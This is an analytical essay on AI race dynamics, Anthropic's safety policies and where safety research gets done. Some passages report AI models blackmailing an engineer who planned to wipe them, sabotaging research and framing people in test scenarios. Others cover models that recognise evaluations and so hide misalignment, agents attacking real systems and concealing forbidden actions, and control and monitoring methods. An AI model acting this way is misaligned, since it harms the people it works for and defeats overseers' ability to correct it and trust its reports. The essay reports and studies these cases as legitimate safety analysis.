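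An early launch is often best when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and the best wait is also short when research is very fast, because most of the safety work is soon done. Bostrom then allows for people who care less about distant years, who value their first extra century more than their tenth, and who expect life after AI to be twice as good. With a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, these changes lengthen the best delay only from 8 months to 1.1 years.

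Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it directly. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before releasing it. In one version of the model, researchers remove danger at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If such a system were five years away and the risk were 20%, the ideal would be to have it immediately and then wait about 15 months before releasing it.

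This is about as strong a case for capabilities research as anyone worried about extinction could make, but it works only if the developer stops before release. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, so a company that paused alone would have little time before others caught up. He also warns that a badly designed pause, whoever imposes it, could do more harm than good.

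His death rate overstates the harm of waiting. A constant 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 remaining years, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the near future. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, using 0.8% in his formula raises the best delay from 8 months to nearly 11 years. That is slightly too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at 1% a year the best delay is more than eight years.

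### The replies to Bostrom

The results also change substantially for anyone who cares even a little about future generations. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months and still expect to live about 1,000 years. The reader kept Bostrom's high death rate, so this correction is separate from lowering that rate, and both favour waiting.

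Other critics rejected the whole approach. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today also want happy lives for their children and a world that continues after them. Bostrom replied that he studies the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated morality and does not endorse it on its own. He added that people love their parents as well as their children, and that older people gain most from faster progress.

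Several commenters asked why the main results ignore the chance of longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom answered that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, people would lose much less by waiting. He does show that a medical breakthrough could justify much longer waits, but he never estimates how likely one is.

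The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has more to gain from speed than most people if Bostrom's model is right. He worries that politicians will take Bostrom's paper literally as a guide to policy. Bostrom says his models do not support any particular policy by themselves, but readers can remember the surgery comparison much more easily than that caveat.

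### Whether selfish people should want to wait

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He does not think the medical and economic benefits justify building superintelligence with present knowledge, a view that runs against his employer's commercial interests. He thinks they probably don't justify it even for someone entirely selfish, because a delay of at least a few years would give researchers time to make it safer.

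Extending the one-year example to five years gives a rough test of Bostrom's claim. With a 20% risk and a death rate of 0.8%, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 16.7%. Safety researchers would have to remove about a sixth of the risk, or less than 4% of it a year, and Bostrom calls 10% a year moderate progress. With the 2.5% death rate he uses, they would have to more than halve the risk, to below 9.2%.

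For the average person, Carlsmith is probably right at risks of this size, unless safety research is close to useless. Delay leads to deaths, but launching at a 20% risk leads to far more in expectation, and even modest progress on safety makes up for several years of waiting. Some people could still reasonably want an earlier launch. For a patient with a 10% chance of dying within the year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the launch risk from 20% to about 11%. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should take this into account.

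Carlsmith's and Bostrom's views are closer than they first appear, since both see value in some delay, but they may differ more over when it should happen. If researchers learn most from a finished system, a year's delay just before release is more useful than a year's delay now. Delaying now makes more sense if people doubt that anyone will stop once the system exists and rivals are close behind.

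All these calculations assume that someone can choose when the whole world develops superintelligence, which no company can do. Carlsmith thinks the only viable reason for anyone to develop it now is that others might build it anyway. If he is right, a frontier company has to show that its own involvement makes catastrophe less likely. It cannot justify its work by pointing to cures for cancer, because its rivals would probably find those too.

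## What one more safety-minded company does to its competitors

People who say that others will build superintelligence anyway may mean that someone will build it, that they will build it just as soon, or that they will build it just as carelessly. A safety-minded company has the strongest case for joining the race if all three are true. If others would have built it years later, the company has brought the danger forward, and if they would have been just as careful without it, the company has nothing to contribute.

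There is good evidence that other companies would build frontier AI without Anthropic. OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing general AI before Anthropic existed. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months and the gap to Chinese models at six to twelve. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, a rival would probably match its best models within months.

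This reasoning works for each company individually. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would achieve little, even if all of them could stop together. American competition law makes it harder for them to agree to stop. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways companies could cooperate, such as testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a trial of such testing in 2025. But a pause agreed between competitors can look like an illegal restriction of output, and Felstead thinks the risk of a lawsuit may deter companies even if they would win.

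It is much harder to know whether others would have built it as soon. A gap of a few months shows how quickly rivals could catch up with Anthropic now, but not how fast they would have moved without ever having to compete with it.

### The argument from authoritarian states

Amodei thinks a pause would be wrong as well as impractical, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning behind this view before arguing against it. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who that is, and that a rival is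 already racing or soon will be.

Suppose two states each score 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is worse for the winner than these scores suggest, because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, from a takeover by misaligned AI to a preventive war. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. They also doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain complete dominance.

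They also object that a state's rival may race only because the state does. Suppose that if the state races, its rival is certain to race too, so racing scores 2. Holding back scores 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, so holding back is better if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to follow. The scores only rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little, but the example shows why the rival's likely response matters so much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think China is not one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though that judgement could quickly go out of date.

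Even if the United States must stay ahead of China, it may not need Anthropic to do so, since OpenAI and Google are American too. Anthropic can instead point to its policies on China. It supports limits on chip exports there, and Amodei says it is the only frontier company that refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control. These policies may help, but they are a separate contribution from building a better model than OpenAI's. An American lead of six to twelve months also leaves some room for caution. Amodei accepts this, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely and often criticises them.

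### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could make teams careless even if all of them want to avoid a disaster. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

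A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and the difference in value between winning and losing to an equally careful rival is se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is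 at least as large as en.

This risk rises with the number of teams, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Hostility between teams also raises it, by making defeat worse. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to races in which μ is 1.

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
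|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close drops precautions to stay in front. This is awkward for anyone who wants companies to publish what their models can do, since that information helps regulators but also lets competitors see how close the race is.

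An extra team can also make the race safer. If skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

All the teams in the model dread disaster equally, while Anthropic says it is more careful than its rivals, but the model is easy to extend to include a more careful team. In a race between two hostile teams that know nothing about capability, the risk is 50%. Adding a third team like them raises it to 67%. If the third team instead always chooses complete safety, and the others know it will, the risk stays at about 50%. The careful team puts very little pressure on the others, but it wins only about 4% of the time, so it barely lowers the risk. To make the race safer,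 it would have to be much more capable than its rivals or get them to behave differently.

### An experiment with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race for money in pairs, with each player running a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

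A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds they had played Unsafe, and its maximum was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version.

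The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both riskier versions and 64% of the time in the 10% version. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction.

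They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were roughly twice as high. This may partly reflect lasting differences between pairs. When the researchers allowed for those differences in another analysis, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

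The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the carelessness came from competition. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who had no part in the race. The experiment modestly supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals. Caution might spread the same way, but testing that would require pairing people with an opponent who always played Safe.

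### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy depends on caution spreading to its competitors. Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean competition that pushes companies towards safer practices. He says it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic tries to show that a safer practice is workable, then relies on its rivals to adopt it out of self-interest.

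Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in it. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods so that other companies can copy them, and its risk analyses so that governments can regulate better, including by passing laws that bind companies that would never have followed Anthropic's example.

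The recruitment effect is plausible because frontier companies compete fiercely for few researchers, but it is hard to check because Amodei describes it only in general terms and the evidence is in private conversations. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

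Customers don't always reward caution. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate research. In a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei complains that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that competitors sometimes win customers by promising fewer restrictions. Anthropic has kept the filters, but commercial pressure in this market favours companies with weaker ones.

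Anthropic's record on regulation is also mixed. Amodei says the company played a key part in passing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and wanted a stronger version of it. But in 2026 Anthropic sent Congress a draft federal bill that Calvin says would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

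The race to the top also requires Anthropic to race on capabilities. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can still influence the others from second place, though less powerfully.

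### What happened to safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best public test of the race to the top. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. In September 2023 Anthropic published its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stricter safeguards whenever a model crossed a set threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

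To meet the standard in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic built better filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies added similar filters. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frameworks from frontier developers. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs.

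Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Governments were already pressing companies about safety in late 2023, when Britain held the first international AI safety summit, and the later laws would have forced frontier companies to write frameworks. But legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. Anthropic's example most likely led companies to write frameworks a year or two earlier, and to write them as thresholds tied to safeguards.

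Anthropic then loosened its policy in stages. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but allowed six months between full rounds of tests instead of three. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that the three-month interval had led to rushed testing. It also admits to small breaches in the first year, including tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities.

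In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for each safety level before it had built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it switched on its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of outsiders getting past the filters. That may be right, but a company that sets its own standard can change it just before having to meet it. Mowshowitz complains that the requirements changed when they became inconvenient.

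### The end of the unconditional pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". News outlets reported that the company had abandoned its promise to pause.

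In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development of highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to wait if even one close competitor has weak safeguards.

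A promise to pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation, which may well be the usual one. With rivals so close behind, Anthropic will rarely have a clear lead, and it cannot count on all of them being careful. It removed the commitment because careless developers could gain ground while a careful one paused, though it wrote that this problem had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic defends this by arguing that a developer who stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. The same argument kept Hubinger at the company but no longer convinced Coxon. Anthropic adds that if it stopped, it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. But any company can argue this way, and if they all accept the argument, nobody stops. An unconditional promise could at least have shown rivals that one competitor would not exploit their caution.

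Competition caused only part of the change. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the causes were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also gives reasons that would apply to a company with no rivals. Its thresholds proved hard to measure. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low. Longer laboratory trials were inconclusive, and newer models had appeared by the time they ended. Some of the planned safeguards may also be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND judges that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

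A company without competitors would therefore have had to rewrite the thresholds too. But it would have had much less reason to make pausing depend on what others did, so the condition on pausing is the change most clearly due to competition.

The revision also weakens the race to the top. People who join Anthropic because of a practice can't be sure it will last. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Rivals that copied the framework can copy the looser version just as easily, and can now cite Anthropic as a precedent.

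Version 3.0 did add some outside scrutiny. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with independent review in some cases, and to set public but nonbinding safety goals. Later revisions let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews, and clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it chooses. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still does not commit the company to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

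Outside assessments of Anthropic are mixed. Mowshowitz notes that METR, which now has evaluators embedded at the company, questioned the methods behind one of its risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still not good enough, and a company can be better than its competitors on safety while falling far short of what superintelligence would require.

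### Whether Anthropic has sped up the race

Anthropic cautiously held back its first Claude model in 2022, and OpenAI set off the chatbot boom that November with ChatGPT. By 2026 Anthropic was often ahead of its competitors. It had powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June. In the meantime it gave selected partners access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Amodei says the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

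The delay gave defenders time, but a company can still speed up its own progress by using an unreleased model in its research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei now wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

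Calvin's complaints suggest that Anthropic is in a hurry. They include $500 billion in deals for computing power, an in-house chip design team, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude now leading 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Calvin also quotes Anthropic as saying that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's concession that a company can influence others without leading.

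Amodei replied that much of this was ordinary business that began before his call to slow down and follows from a strategy that works far better at the frontier. He accepted that Anthropic had handled some of the other matters badly. He countered Calvin's list with choices that lost the company money or political support, including the delayed release of Mythos, the strict biological filters, and his public call for governments to have the power to block new models. Mowshowitz accepts that these were real sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had little choice.

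These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply maximise profit. They are weaker evidence that it has slowed the field, because a company can give up a month of its lead after speeding up the field by a year. Its founders would probably have kept building AI at OpenAI, so some of its research would have happened anyway. But it brought in new investors and computing power, and gave OpenAI and Google another strong competitor. It has probably sped up AI progress overall, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

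Much depends on how far Anthropic brings superintelligence forward. In Bostrom's case, the risk starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. If Anthropic brings superintelligence forward by three months, the lost research time adds about half a percentage point to the risk, which better standards across the industry could plausibly make up for. If it brings superintelligence forward by two years, its example has to reduce the risk by nearly four points, or about a fifth of the total, to offset the lost research time. Published frameworks and better filters alone are unlikely to do that, especially now that the promise to pause depends on competitors. Anthropic would also need to produce safety research that others could not have done, or help bring about laws that slow every company down.

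## What safety research gains from being done inside

Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers needed frontier models and could get them only by building their own. That argument was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because several companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and retrain, and the best of these are only months behind the leaders. Researchers inside a frontier company still have advantages. They can work with unreleased models, examine the leading models' internals and training, and use far more computing power, and their colleagues can apply a finding to the next model.

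### What outsiders can get

Outside researchers have the least access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz admits in *Claude Mythos* that while only selected partners could use Anthropic's Mythos-class models, he had to take the company's word for much of what they could do. If Amodei is right that Chinese models trail American ones by six to twelve months, outsiders who download the best Chinese models can study roughly what American companies had that long ago. That is recent enough to study most questions about how models work, but too late to find a new danger before a model goes into use.

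Companies sometimes give outsiders access, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI will also admit some embedded evaluators, outside testers with employee-like access. But the company chooses who gets access and can refuse to readmit a critic.

Access to a model's internals matters more as models get better at recognising tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%, but *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk, explains that this was because the model had become much better at recognising the tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, then altered Sonnet's internal activity to suppress that awareness during an audit before release. Someone who could only send Claude messages would have seen the 0% rate but could not have checked it this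 way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the episode as its leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Outsiders can practise the same methods on open-weight models, and some of the tools come from the companies. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved way to identify the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde led the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which temporarily brings in outside researchers. The code and a demonstration on a model from the Chinese Qwen family are public.

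Training runs are much harder to observe from outside. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. An outsider with only the finished model can see that it misbehaves, but not when the misbehaviour began. OpenAI can also compare how models behave in tests and in real use. It found that models which often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when watched.

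Outside researchers can use a grant to pay for plenty of experiments on finished models, but not for a frontier-scale training run to see whether safety training survives it. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for every token, or word fragment, of data. Retraining a model of 32 billion parameters on 3 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. One machine with eight datacentre chips could do that in minutes, and a small grant would cover it. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, but even 1% of that is more than a million times the small run.

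Restrictions on public models also limit outsiders who use them as research assistants. Anthropic has restricted some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities, according to Kiến Thức's *Anthropic thừa nhận Claude quá thận trọng, gây gián đoạn công việc*. This could slow safety experiments as well as capabilities research.

Finally, insiders can more easily get their findings used in products. Mathur reports that Anthropic is revising its training data and practice tasks to improve alignment, and that before using an algorithmic advance, it now assesses whether the advance would make models harder to monitor. A researcher inside the company can influence those choices directly, while an outsider has to publish and hope the company acts on the work. Anthropic also plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing clusters, which should protect it from theft but may make outside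 access harder to arrange.

Nobody, inside or outside the AI companies, has access to the superhuman AI that most worries safety researchers. The essay *structural proxies* points out that much current safety research lays foundations for studying such systems, and that those foundations may turn out to be irrelevant.

### Teaching Claude not to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) drew on most of the advantages of working at Anthropic. The company had found in 2025 that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail people in invented scenarios. In one, a model handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in skybrian's *Teaching Claude why*. Willison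 (2026) quotes a member of the alignment team saying that the exercise was for policymakers and had to be "visceral enough to land with people", so the 96% figure does not represent everyday use.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know why Claude did this. Nearly all of its safety training was conversations with users, but in the scenarios it acted alone with tools. They suspected that in unfamiliar situations Claude relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 did behave considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

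They then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions across three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | 3% |
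| More examples with reasoning (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

Training Claude on thousands of examples of good behaviour achieved little until the examples also included good reasons. Training it on conversations in which it gave advice produced a more surprising result, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to help. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Most of the benefit came from the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

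In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model, and the versions with better initial training kept behaving better than the others. Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

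An outsider could have made part of this discovery. Sonnet 4 was about a year old when the study appeared, so the main experiments did not need a frontier model. A commenter on a Hacker News copy of *Teaching Claude Why* notes that Anthropic did very similar research on open-weight Llama and Qwen models and published the results for others to use. But an outsider lacked the unfinished version of Claude, Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks, and any way to put the method into the next Claude.

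The study has important limits. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like it, so its score is not very informative. Later models may recognise the test, which has been famous since 2025. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario. They say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards if its training encouraged cheating. OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they attacked Hugging Face. Kutasov and colleagues also admit that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

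Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was gloomier. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AIs had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models also reasoned more without writing it down, which made them harder to check.

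The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the test improved the score without improving behaviour elsewhere, and that some other methods carried over much better. Lindsey's judgement suggests that these successes have so far been exceptions. He leads a team that looks inside models, so he has some reason to stress what training alone can't do. But he was also criticising his own employer's product two weeks after it sold shares to the public. His view should lower confidence that the blackmail result will extend to far more capable systems.

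### Results from outside

Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of neural networks, produced one of the most discussed safety results of 2026 using open-weight models. In a preliminary audit of one such model, Qwen3-32B, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of the activity of a neuron, one of the simple units that make up a network. Researchers had long believed that most neurons mix many unrelated concepts, which would make a network very hard to read, but Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence.

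If this holds up, it could eventually help people find deception inside a model without relying on what the model writes, though knowing what each neuron does is still far from knowing what millions of them will do together. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, by Dean Ball of OpenAI, describes hypothetical monitors that would constantly watch a model's internals while it works, but cautions that the field is very far from that and that Cammarata may be wrong. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* calls the work important but partly overstated, since some readers saw a jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons when the two figures are not comparable. He also quotes an observer who noticed that the wildest praise came from OpenAI staff outside the field, while specialists were calmer.

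The result came partly from someone with inside experience, since Cammarata used to work at OpenAI. The work may also move inside, as OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Outsiders have also changed what companies work on. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a weaker but more trusted model check its work. Anthropic's alignment researchers now publish on control too.

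Some of the most ambitious research barely needs a frontier model. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, returned in 2026 to run the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. As a backup, ARC is looking for ways to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations, well enough to predict how it will act in situations that did not appear in its training. ARC cannot yet do this even for the simplest networks, so an unreleased Claude would not help it much at this stage.

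Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Overall, he expects its next few years of work to cut the risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If he is right, that is a large effect for a small organisation. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's model, bringing superintelligence forward by three months would cancel that reduction.

Lindsey's team has moved from trying to understand models fully over the long term to work that should help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team has made a similar shift. The shift makes sense for people who can see today's failures directly and help fix them, but it leaves more of the long-shot research to outsiders.

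### How safety work makes models more capable

A model that understands what people want is easier to control and easier to sell. A method for catching a model's mistakes can also be used to train models on harder tasks. AI systems that automate safety experiments can run capabilities experiments too.

The longest argument over this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop at OpenAI from 2017. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size without this training. Later that year it used the method to train ChatGPT. Critics concluded that safety researchers had helped start the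 boom they feared.

Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay. He thought human feedback was a necessary first step because researchers could not study harder alignment problems until they had solved the simple ones. He argued that human feedback had added little to commercial progress because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would soon have adopted the method anyway. He also warned that leaving models hard to use would hide how capable they were, making progress more abrupt once somebody found out.

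Christiano's argument about replaceability is plausible, since any company selling a chatbot would have wanted it to follow instructions. But it also weakens the case for the safety benefit. If others would soon have developed the method for profit, safety researchers deserve little blame for the boom, but also little credit for better-behaved chatbots. They gained some time to study the method's failures. One failure Christiano now stresses is that penalising bad behaviour may produce a model that still pursues the reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this look more likely.

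In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, mostly from universities and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested how often supposed progress on safety is really progress on capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model. They weighted the benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and measured how well the rankings matched, with 100% for identical rankings and 0% for unrelated ones.

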